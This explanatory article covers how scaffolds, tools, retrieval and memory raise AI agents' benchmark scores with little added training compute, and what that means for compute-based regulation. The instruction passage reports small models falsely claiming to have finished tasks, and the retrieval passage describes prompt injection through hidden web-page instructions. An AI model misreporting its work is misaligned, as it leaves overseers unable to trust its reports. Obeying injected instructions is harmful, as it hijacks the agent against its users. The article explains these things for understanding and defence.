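# Capability added to AI models by scaffolds, tools and teams of agents, and what compute limits can bound

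## What a scaffold is and how compute is counted

A scaffold is the software around an AI model that prompts it, runs the actions it proposes, keeps a record of the work and calls the model again. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, only produce text. A scaffold turns some of that text into computer commands and returns the results to the model. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent, which can work in steps towards a goal. Developers can make an agent considerably more capable by improving its scaffold, without changing the model. However, several laws and proposed international agreements use the amount of computation, or compute, used to train an AI model to determine whether it needs oversight, and work on a scaffold adds very little to that amount.

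The term "scaffold" has no settled definition. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes them and reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines scaffolds broadly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as "external structures built around models" that let them use tools or break up tasks.

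### One software fault, two ways of fixing it

Requests, a Python library for sending messages to web servers, once had a bug that appeared under Python 3.4. If a program gave the request method as raw bytes, written b'GET', the library kept the b and the quotation marks when it converted the method to text, and the request returned the error "404 Not Found". The bug is one of 2,294 in SWE-bench, a benchmark that draws on real bug reports from 12 Python projects and accepts a fix if the project's own tests then pass.

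*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, on these tasks and compared the results with those of the same model answering once. In the one-answer version, a keyword-ranking program picks the files that best match the bug report, and the model writes a patch in a single reply. The model cannot open other files, run the code or test whether the patch works.

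In the scaffold, the model issues one command at a time and receives the output before choosing the next. To fix the Requests fault, the agent found sessions.py, searched it for the conversion and located the problem at line 428. It edited the code to decode bytes before converting them, then wrote a short script that sent a request with a bytes method. The script returned "200 OK". The agent deleted the script and submitted a patch that passed the tests.

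Over the whole benchmark, the one-answer version solved 1.31% of the tasks and the scaffolded version 12.47%, with identical weights. The scaffold let the model act and see the consequences, but the model also used far more computation, and the average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59. A comparison on a subset of 300 tasks partly separates these two effects. The one-answer version solved 2.67% of the subset. GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary Linux command line solved 11.0%, at $1.46 per solved task, and with commands that Yang and colleagues had designed for a language model it solved 18.0%, at $1.67. The specially designed commands therefore added seven percentage points while raising the cost per solved task by only $0.21.

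How much a scaffold adds depends on the model and on what it has to work with. *LAGO* (2026) notes that published scores for a single model on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark, vary from 25% to 62% with the scaffold and the length of input it allows. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with the same three scaffolds on a harder benchmark. Scores varied across scaffolds by only 0.9 points for one model but by 7.5 for another. A scaffold can also suit a model poorly. In *Putting It All into Context* (2025), the scores of two existing scaffolds fell to 11% and 18.8% when they were used unaltered with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. Simply placing the code in that model's long input worked better.

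### What people add, and what training changes

SWE-agent contains most of the things people add to models. Its opening message explains the available commands, gives tips (such as reproducing the fault before trying to fix it) and shows a worked example from another project. Writing such instructions is called prompting. The commands for searching, viewing and editing files are tools. A tool is anything outside the model that an agent can call, such as a code interpreter, a search engine or a laboratory robot. Retrieval means fetching documents relevant to the task and placing them in the model's input. The keyword ranking did this for the one-answer version, so even that model was not entirely bare. Memory is whatever the scaffold carries over from earlier steps or tasks. SWE-agent keeps the last five command outputs in full and shortens each older one to a single line, which leaves room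 for more steps. Orchestration means coordinating many model calls, or several agents, on one task. For example, one agent might write patches while another tries to break them.

None of this changes the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Developers pretrain a model on a very large body of data and then adjust it in post-training, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

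Post-training can also take little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines one post-training stage of Tülu 405B, an open model. The stage took about 5 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, one 80,000th of the roughly 4 × 10^25 used to train the original model, and raised an average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Because the stage altered the weights, its operations still count as training compute, whereas rewriting a scaffold adds none.

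The border between model and scaffold can move. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model paired with a harness, and reports that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and recovery from errors into the model itself.

### Counting operations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them. When a token passes through a model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training begins with the same forward pass and then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass costs about 4 FLOP more, which brings the total to 6.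 Write N for the number of active parameters, D for the number of training tokens and T for the number of tokens in a task:

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N × T

Many models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. Erben and colleagues therefore advise counting only the "active" parameters, meaning those used for a given token. The European Commission (2025) gives the same training formula in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. Its example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

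A much larger model might have 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The last column of the table converts FLOP into time on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, assuming it runs at half its peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Activity | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10,000 chips for 28 days |
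| One direct answer | 10,000 | 2 × 10^15 | one chip for 4 seconds |
| An agent's task | 1 million | 2 × 10^17 | one chip for about 7 minutes |
| A long agent's task | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | one chip for about 11 hours |

A million tokens is an ordinary amount for an agent to use on a task. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard as of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks, using an average of 1.09 million tokens and costing $1.29 per task. In the same scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 512,000 tokens and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 5.92 million.

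Dividing the training formula by the inference formula cancels the parameter count and leaves 3 × D / T. Training the model in the table therefore takes as much compute as running it on 60 million tasks of a million tokens each, or 600,000 tasks of 100 million tokens each. Total inference compute can exceed training compute only if the model runs more tasks than this or uses far more tokens per task.

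### What the estimates leave out

Both formulas count only the work that grows with the number of parameters. They leave out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more work as the text gets longer. In a standard dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), attention increases compute by a fraction of roughly L / (12 × w), where L is the length of the text in tokens and w is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside it. A dense model with 100 billion parameters might have a width of 10,000. Attention then adds less than 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and doubles the compute at 120,000 tokens. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute, so the doubling happens at longer lengths. Because the training formula omits attention, the Commission's guidelines reserve it for models that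 are large in relation to their input.

For agents, the formula can err by more in the opposite direction, overstating compute. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each step adds 5,000 tokens to its record. The finished record holds 100,000 tokens, but the scaffold sends the whole record with every call, so the model receives 5,000 + 10,000 + 15,000 and so on up to 100,000, a total of 1.05 million tokens. Providers can store the intermediate results for text that the model has already processed. When they do, the new work is nearer to 100,000 tokens, and applying the formula to 1.05 million overstates the compute about tenfold. The formula also ignores the computation inside the tools. Running a project's tests takes little compute, but a physical simulation may take more than the model that requested it.

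The formula 6 × N × D estimates the training compute of the run that produced the final weights. It omits earlier trial runs, failed experiments and the training of any other models that helped, for instance by grading answers. The formula fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model first generates many attempts, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and may then learn from only some of them.

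A second way to estimate the total is to multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can disagree by up to a factor of two. An error of that size matters to a developer just below a legal limit, but it hardly affects the comparison in the table, where training uses 600,000 times as much compute as even the long task.

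### Three meanings of "negligible compute"

The claim that scaffolds need negligible compute can refer to the compute used to develop the scaffold, the compute it adds to the model's training total, or the compute it adds each time someone uses the scaffold.

Developing a scaffold usually takes little compute. LiteLLM's *mini-swe-agent* page describes the scaffold behind the Vals AI scores as 100 lines of Python that give the model a command line and no custom tools. Writing that code takes almost no compute, but testing it takes some. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at 1.09 million tokens each, would take the example model about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. At the price Vals AI recorded for Claude Opus 5, the pass would cost $645. A hundred rounds of revision, with a full test after each, would use just under 0.1% of the compute of the training run. An automated search that fully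 tested 10,000 designs would use about 9%, which is not negligible, but few developers need to work that way. Yang and colleagues settled the main design of SWE-agent by studying a small set of hand-picked examples, then ran a sweep over a few remaining settings.

A scaffold adds nothing to the training total by definition, because Erben and colleagues exclude any technique that improves performance without changing parameters. If a developer later trains the model on records of its work inside the scaffold, that training counts toward the total.

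Cost per task varies most. In the 300-task comparison above, the purpose-built commands raised the number of solved tasks by 64% and the average bill by 14%, so that scaffold needed little by all three measures. Dollars are only a rough stand-in for FLOP, since providers charge different prices for tokens read and tokens written. On the full benchmark, using an agent instead of a single answer multiplied the bill by about twelve. Scaffolds that generate hundreds of candidate answers or run teams of agents can multiply it much further, though they are still short programs and add nothing to the training total.

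### Why regulators count compute

Regulators count training compute because it is one of the few facts about a model they can get early. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, that developers can estimate the figure before training starts, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. Large training runs also need scarce, expensive chips. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, and few organisations can assemble that many. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which the example model just exceeds. Heim and Koessler regard compute as an imperfect proxy for risk, suited to a first filter. They also distinguish the model, meaning its weights and source code,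 from the system, meaning everything beyond them. Training compute is a property of the model, but people use and misuse the system. It is therefore an open question whether a limit on compute, in training or in use, can bound what a deployed system can do, or whether the rules also need triggers based on measured capability.

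## Expressing a scaffold's gain as extra training compute

A scaffold's ten-point gain on a coding benchmark cannot be compared directly with another's five-point gain on a test of general knowledge, or with a legal limit written in FLOP. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the scaffold or other addition. A gain of 5 means that a model with the addition performs as well as a model without it trained with five times the compute.

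The paper dates from December 2023, and its numbers are for models from 2020 to 2023 (GPT-3 to GPT-4), so they are mainly of historical interest. Researchers still use its method.

### Five classes of enhancement

Davidson and colleagues sorted the additions into five classes. The table gives one example of each, with costs relative to the original model.

| Class | Example | Changes weights? | Gain | One-time training | Compute per answer |
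|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Yes | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning before it answers | No | over 9 on several benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, which searches through possible programs and learns from failed tests | No | over 10 on short Python problems | none | about 80 times |
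| Solution choice | A verifier rates 100 answers and submits the best | Only in the verifier | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and a Python interpreter checked | Yes | over 22 on coding | 0.04% | unchanged |

They call all five "post-training enhancements", although prompting and scaffolding involve no training. Data enhancements always change the model's weights. Tool use also changed them in the examples they surveyed, but SWE-agent shows that it doesn't have to. Solution choice requires training if it uses a verifier, which is a separate fine-tuned model, but not if it takes the most common of many answers.

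Most of the gains Davidson and colleagues estimated exceed 5, and some exceed 20. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collaborated on the study, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 in its summary. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, not counting human labour or the extra compute spent on every answer. The evidence is most limited for scaffolds. Besides LATS, Davidson and colleagues list one scaffold that explores branching lines of reasoning and one that splits a program into small functions, but they found too little data to estimate a gain for either.

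### Converting points into a multiplier

A model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and p\* with the enhancement. C′ is the estimated training compute a model would need to score p\* without the enhancement. The gain is C′ / C. This definition assumes that developers trained the models as efficiently as possible, so that C and C′ are the smallest amounts of compute that reach p and p\* without the enhancement.

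Davidson and colleagues looked for suitable pairs of models in published results rather than running their own experiments. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting outscored the 540-billion-parameter version answering directly. Both versions had trained on 780 billion tokens, so the token counts cancel in the formula 6 × N × D and the compute ratio is 540 / 62, or about 9. Because the smaller model scored higher, the gain from prompting is equivalent to at least about 9 times the training compute.

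Where no such pair exists, the conversion needs to know how fast scores rise with training compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase adds s points. Multiplying compute by a factor G then adds s × log₁₀(G) points. If a scaffold adds d points, the two improvements are equal when

s × log₁₀(G) = d, which gives G = 10^(d/s)

With 12 points from the scaffold and 10 points per tenfold increase, G is 10^1.2, or about 16.

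The increase in compute need not be tenfold. In one case Davidson and colleagues examined, a verifier trained on human checks of every reasoning step beat one trained only on final answers by 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so they put the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the training compute.

### How the answer moves with the task

Because s is in the exponent, modest differences in s between benchmarks change the gain a great deal. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that a tenfold increase in compute went with about 12 more points on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and about 17 on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, where the trend was much noisier. A scaffold that added 12 points would have a gain of about 10 on GPQA Diamond and about 5 on the MATH problems.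 On a benchmark where a tenfold increase in compute added only 4 points, the same 12 points would be a gain of 1,000.

Some of the larger published figures come from slopes of this kind. LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler scaffold on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Davidson and colleagues estimated a slope of 15 points from just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and calculated a gain of about 400, which they call very uncertain. With a slope of 20 points, the gain would have been about 90.

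The straight line also fails at both ends of a benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored no better than chance, so s there is close to zero and almost any improvement converts into an enormous multiplier. Near the top, scores flatten because they cannot pass 100%. An S-shaped curve fits better. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a draft written for the risk-assessment work of the organisation SaferAI, fitted one to HumanEval, the set of short Python problems in the LATS example. On such a curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds a constant k to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of problems solved. The gain becomes

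G = 10^((log-odds of p\* − log-odds of p) / k)

Their fit gives k ≈ 1.16. With that value, a rise from 44% to 56% is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 2.6, and a rise from 85% to 97%, also 12 points, is equivalent to multiplying it by about 31.

A single addition can help on some tasks and not on others. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on arithmetic and factual knowledge and over 7 on question answering, but it showed no significant improvement in translation, despite having a translation tool.

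### Where the multiplier misleads

The large PaLM model had trained on too few tokens for its size, so its extra compute improved it less than it could have, which makes chain-of-thought prompting look better by comparison. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models they expected to be better trained, and on seven benchmarks the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2. Part of the drop is probably because these tasks involved less mathematics. An eighth benchmark produced a meaningless 0.05, because the model with 175 billion parameters scored below the one with 52 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting still raised the larger model's score on that benchmark by more than ten points.

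Comparing models from different families adds another error. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a scaffold roughly doubled Qwen3-8B's score to 8.9% on AppWorld, a test of tasks in simulated apps, passing DeepSeek-Coder 33B's 7.1%. The parameter counts suggest a gain of at least fourfold, but the models have different developers and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the scaffold's effect.

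The selection of results also biases the estimates upwards. Researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique does best, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain among the pairs they found on each benchmark. A figure such as "over 20" can therefore be a sound lower bound for one benchmark and still overstate the technique's gain on others.

The gain has no finite value for many agents. A language model that only returns text cannot send a request to a live server or operate a laboratory robot, however long it trains, so no C′ exists. A very high finite value may mean that training helps little on the task rather than that the scaffold helps a lot. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one scaffold with another instead of with a bare model, though the result then depends on which scaffold is the baseline.

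When developers combine techniques, the gains multiply only if the points add up. At 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, two scaffolding techniques worth 12 points each have a 16-fold gain individually, and a gain of about 250-fold together if they jointly add 24 points. If they mostly correct the same mistakes and jointly add only 15 points, the combined gain is 32-fold. Techniques can also contribute unevenly. Adding six in succession to a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, raised the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six steps slightly lowered that share.

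### SaferAI's attempt at a forecast

After a model's weights are published or stolen, other people can keep adding tools and scaffolds to it for years. To estimate how fast such a model would improve, Lifland, Becker and Campos collected gains from papers of 2020 to 2023, used their judgement to adjust them to an imagined "average task", and combined them, discounting for overlap.

The discount sorts the five classes from the largest gain to the smallest. It keeps the largest as it is, raises the next to the power M, the one after that to the power M², and so on, then multiplies the results. M is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well the classes combine. Lifland and colleagues set it at 0.6, a value they call arbitrary. By October 2023 their class totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The combined gain is about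 45,000 with M at 0.6, about 1,200 with M at 0.3 and about 2.4 million with M at 0.8.

The growth rate depends on the same guess. Their central estimate is a tenfold gain each year, with a range from fourfold to fortyfold as M goes from 0.3 to 0.8. The wide range supports their warning not to take the number too seriously.

They could not determine how well enhancements combine, because hardly any published experiments test them both separately and together. In the one case they could check, on HotpotQA, they credited a simple action loop called ReAct with a gain of 4 and LATS with a gain of 400. To their surprise, the two together reached about 1,800, slightly more than the product. They also could not separate the effect of better techniques from the effect of using more inference compute. By their count, LATS used about 168 times the inference compute of a single answer, double the earlier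 estimate.

Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any set of additions to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap its gain on that task below 10,000. They did not know where the cap lies for other models and tasks. For future work, they recommended running experiments and mostly tracking raw scores on the tasks of interest, without converting them into compute.

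### Estimates since 2025

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey for scaffolds on models of 2025 or 2026. The closest work is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), which applies the S-curve method to models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its central estimate is a gain of about 10, within a range of 1 to 100, on mathematics and science benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the effect (on a logarithmic scale) came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. The training changes the weights, so the figure is weak evidence about scaffolds. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) still cites the tenfold gain when assessing whether legal limits on training compute can hold.

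One recent experiment allows a rough conversion for a scaffold. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the scaffold around gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and compared the result with the larger gpt-oss-120b in the original scaffold. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, according to Ruiloba Portilla. On LawBench, where the model has to name the criminal charges in a case, the new scaffold added 25.1 points on a single attempt and the larger model added 9.1. At that rate, the scaffold's gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 9^(25.1/9.1), or more than 400.

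Kim and colleagues also gave each system 64 attempts per case and counted the case as solved if any attempt succeeded. The small model solved 53% in its original scaffold and 56% in the new one, while the larger model solved 60%. The same calculation gives 9^(3/7), or about 2.6. Both figures rely on a slope estimated from only two models, and the first extrapolates far beyond the ninefold difference between those models. But the gap between the figures is real, because the new scaffold mostly made the small model more reliable on cases it could already solve occasionally, and extra attempts have much the same effect.

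A scaffold's gain also depends on how hard the questions are. On HotpotQA, rewritten scaffolds helped Qwen3-8B outscore Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, overall but never on the questions labelled hard. Evidence conflicts on whether gains shrink as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports smaller gains for stronger Claude models, while *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found no reliable decline.

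Training compute has also become harder to define as a unit. The method compares a scaffold with more pretraining, but models now learn much of what they can do in coding and science through reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss, the usual measure of how well a raw model predicts text, does not depend on that later stage. "Ten times the training compute" could therefore mean ten times the pretraining, ten times the reinforcement learning or some mixture, and each would give a different score for the scaffold to match.

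## A single agent: instructions, action loop, tools, retrieval and memory

A multiplier measures the size of a scaffold's gain but does not identify which part of the scaffold produced it. The main parts of a single-model agent's scaffold are instructions, an action loop, tools, retrieval and memory, and each supplies something the weights lack.

### Instructions and worked examples

The scaffold places its instructions before the task in every call to the model, often with a worked example. The model predicts each token from all the text before it, so an example of a correctly written command makes it more likely to write its own commands correctly.

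In SWE-agent, the example helped only slightly. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the 300-task subset with it and 16.3% without it, a difference of five tasks. Instructions also take up room in the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can process in one call. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small open models that run on a consumer graphics card. The scaffold's fixed instructions take up 774 tokens of a window of about 32,000. A scaffold with 20,000 tokens of instructions would leave such a model only about 12,000 tokens for everything else.

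Instructions don't guarantee that a model will comply. Small models often report a task as finished when the file they were supposed to produce does not exist. When the model reports that it has finished, the Mingbird scaffold checks the working folder and rejects the claim if a check fails. Wang and Huang switched off five of the six interventions of this kind and ran the agent on 18 tasks not used in the design. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). The gap remained when they put the same instruction into the task text for every version of the scaffold.

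Guo and colleagues point out that better wording also cannot supply facts the model never learned or track a situation that changes during the work. To do either, the model has to act and read the results.

### The reason-act-observe loop

Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave the standard loop its name in *ReAct* (2022), short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a short piece of reasoning and proposes an action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, or observation, to the record. The model then receives the longer record and proposes its next action. Wang and Huang trace the dominant design of today's agents back to this loop, which fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

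```
record = instructions + worked example + task
repeat up to max_steps times:
    reply = model(record)            # reasoning and a proposed action
    if reply contains a final answer:
        return the answer
    action = extract_action(reply)
    if action is badly formatted or not allowed:
        observation = error message
    else:
        observation = run(action)
    record = shorten(record + reply + observation)
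return "step limit reached"
```

Suppose the task is to find how many years after the Golden Gate Bridge the Humber Bridge opened, and the agent has an encyclopedia search and a calculator. An invented but typical run looks like this:

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both opening years are needed. | search: Golden Gate Bridge | "... opened in May 1937 ..." |
| 2 | Next, the second bridge. | search: Humber suspension bridge | No page with this title. Similar titles: Humber Bridge, River Humber |
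| 3 | The first suggestion fits. | search: Humber Bridge | "... opened to traffic in June 1981 ..." |
| 4 | Subtract the years. | calculate: 1981 − 1937 | 44 |
| 5 | The question is answered. | finish: 44 years | The loop ends |

The written reasoning has no effect outside the model, but it stays in the record and influences the next action. Yao and colleagues tested PaLM 540B with and without written reasoning in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. The best success rate was 71% with reasoning and 45% without it.

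The loop was less helpful on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents. PaLM answered 27.4% correctly with ReAct and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory without search. Among the wrong answers that Yao and colleagues examined, invented facts caused 56% of the errors made from memory and none of those made with ReAct. Empty or unhelpful search results caused 23% of the ReAct errors. Combining the two methods raised the score to 35.1%.

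The loop can fail at almost every line of the pseudocode. The model may format an action wrongly, repeat a failed action until it reaches the step limit, or give a final answer too early. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If observations let it repair half of its mistakes, the effective success rate per step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing the task rises to about 60%. Much of a scaffold's value on long tasks therefore depends on whether its observations reveal mistakes.

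### Commands and error messages

The agent in the trace recovered at step 2 because the error message listed similar titles. Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent's commands to help the model recover from errors in the same way. When an edit would introduce a syntax error, the scaffold rejects it and shows the model the error, the proposed code and the original lines. To find out which design choices mattered, they changed one at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300-task subset. With the full design, the model solved 18.0% of the tasks.

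| Part | Full design | Alternative | Solved with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Edit command that rejects syntax errors | Edit command without the check | 15.0% |
| Editing | Edit command that rejects syntax errors | No edit command, only the ordinary command line | 10.3% |
| Searching | One short list of all matches | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Searching | One short list of all matches | No special search command | 15.7% |
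| Reading files | 100 lines at a time | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| Reading files | 100 lines at a time | The whole file | 12.7% |
| Earlier outputs | Last five in full | All in full | 15.0% |

One percentage point is three tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance. The agent did worse with a search command that showed matches one at a time than with no search command. It tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. Showing it whole files or the full history also lowered the score.

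Early mistakes were also hard to recover from. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. The syntax check catches errors while they are still easy to fix, before later edits build on them, but it doesn't make the model better at writing code.

Mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line scaffold from the first section, has none of these commands. It runs ordinary shell commands, each in a fresh shell. Claude Opus 5 reached its 97% on SWE-bench Verified this way, so a current model does not need special commands for these tasks. It still needs the loop and the command line, because without them it could not run any tests.

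### Running code

A command line also lets an agent write and run programs. The model writes the code, and the scaffold runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, then returns the output or error message. A language model calculating token by token can get any digit wrong, but an interpreter executes each instruction exactly and can repeat it millions of times. The answer will still be wrong if the program solves the wrong problem. Programs can also run forever or print enough output to fill the context window.

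ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, shows how much difference this can make. Its small puzzle games come without stated rules or goals, so the agent has to work them out by playing. At each step it receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses an action. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

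ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an OpenAI model from September 2026 wrote and ran code while playing. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. As new features appeared, it added one program for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter.

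The scaffold can also require this way of working. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of moves so far and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% in this scaffold, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's standard one. The comparison somewhat overstates the scaffold's benefit, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Designers can also study the public games while building a scaffold, but neither advantage is likely to explain most of an 82-point difference.

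Small models can use the method too. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team Tufa Labs won a June 2026 prize for open-source entries with a small open model that played by writing and running Python.

### Web search and document retrieval

Code can calculate only from information the agent already has. A model's weights contain no information from private files or about events after its training data ended, and only an unreliable version of facts that were rare in that data. Web search and retrieval supply this information by adding text to the context window.

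With web search, the model writes a query and the scaffold returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The model chooses a page, and the scaffold fetches its text. Retrieval from a document store usually takes more preparation. The developer splits the documents into passages and runs each through an embedding model, which converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the scaffold converts it in the same way and measures how closely its vector q points in the same direction as the vector d of each passage:

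similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The scaffold puts the most similar passages in the model's input. Keyword ranking, used in the one-answer version of the SWE-bench test, instead scores passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words.

Retrieval takes far less compute than training on the same documents. For the example model with 100 billion active parameters and a store of 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, one training pass over the store would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^10, or 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the model might still fail to reproduce a detail that appeared only once. Converting the store into vectors with an embedding model of 500 million parameters takes about 10^19 FLOP, one six-hundredth as much. Reading five retrieved passages of 500 tokens then adds only 5 × 10^14 FLOP per question.

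*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the quality of retrieval matters. It took difficult web-research questions and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, so that every system searched the same material. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula. When an embedding model replaced BM25, GPT-5 answered 70.1% correctly and made fewer searches. Search-R1, a small open model trained to search, answered 3.86% correctly with BM25. Better retrieval therefore helped the strong model a lot, but the weak model remained far behind even with access to the same documents.

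The simplest retrieval failure is that the search misses the right passage. If a question depends on three passages and the search finds each with 80% probability, independently, it finds all three only 51% of the time. An agent can improve those odds by searching again with different words. It may also retrieve the right passage but ignore it, or rely on an outdated page. Web pages can also contain hidden instructions meant to take over the agent, an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives the page and its own instructions as one stream of text and may not distinguish them, so the scaffold has to limit the damage, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends data anywhere.

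### Memory beyond the context window

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend any earlier information the model needs. The scaffold can resend the whole record of a short task, but the record of a long task eventually exceeds the context window, and the scaffold then has to choose what to keep.

The crudest method is to drop the oldest text. The model can also write notes to a file and read them later, or the scaffold can have it summarise the record and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. An agent can store skills, such as the programs GPT-6 Astra wrote for the maze game, and reuse them without working them out again. Another option is to save everything outside the context window and search it when needed. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a method that lets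 a model write code to search a complete history of what it saw and did.

Summaries, notes and stored programs can all lose or distort information. A summary may leave out a detail that matters 200 steps later. When the model rereads its notes, it may mistake a wrong guess for an established fact. A stored program may stop working when the situation changes.

A comparison in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) isolates the effect of memory fairly well. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each action. ARC Prize's standard scaffold discarded this reasoning after every move, leaving the model with a list of past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a 64-by-64 grid takes about 4,100 characters, so the record held only about 40 screens. GPT-5.6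 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, with less and less of its early play on record.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the scaffold kept the private reasoning from earlier moves and compacted old messages instead of dropping them. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about one sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The weights were the same and the agent gained no new tools or facts about the games, so the improvement came from retaining more information between moves. OpenAI published only the combined result, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed. The gap between 38.3% and the 95.35% scored with the scaffold of Zeng and colleagues gives a rough idea of what writing and testing programs can add to better memory.

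### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

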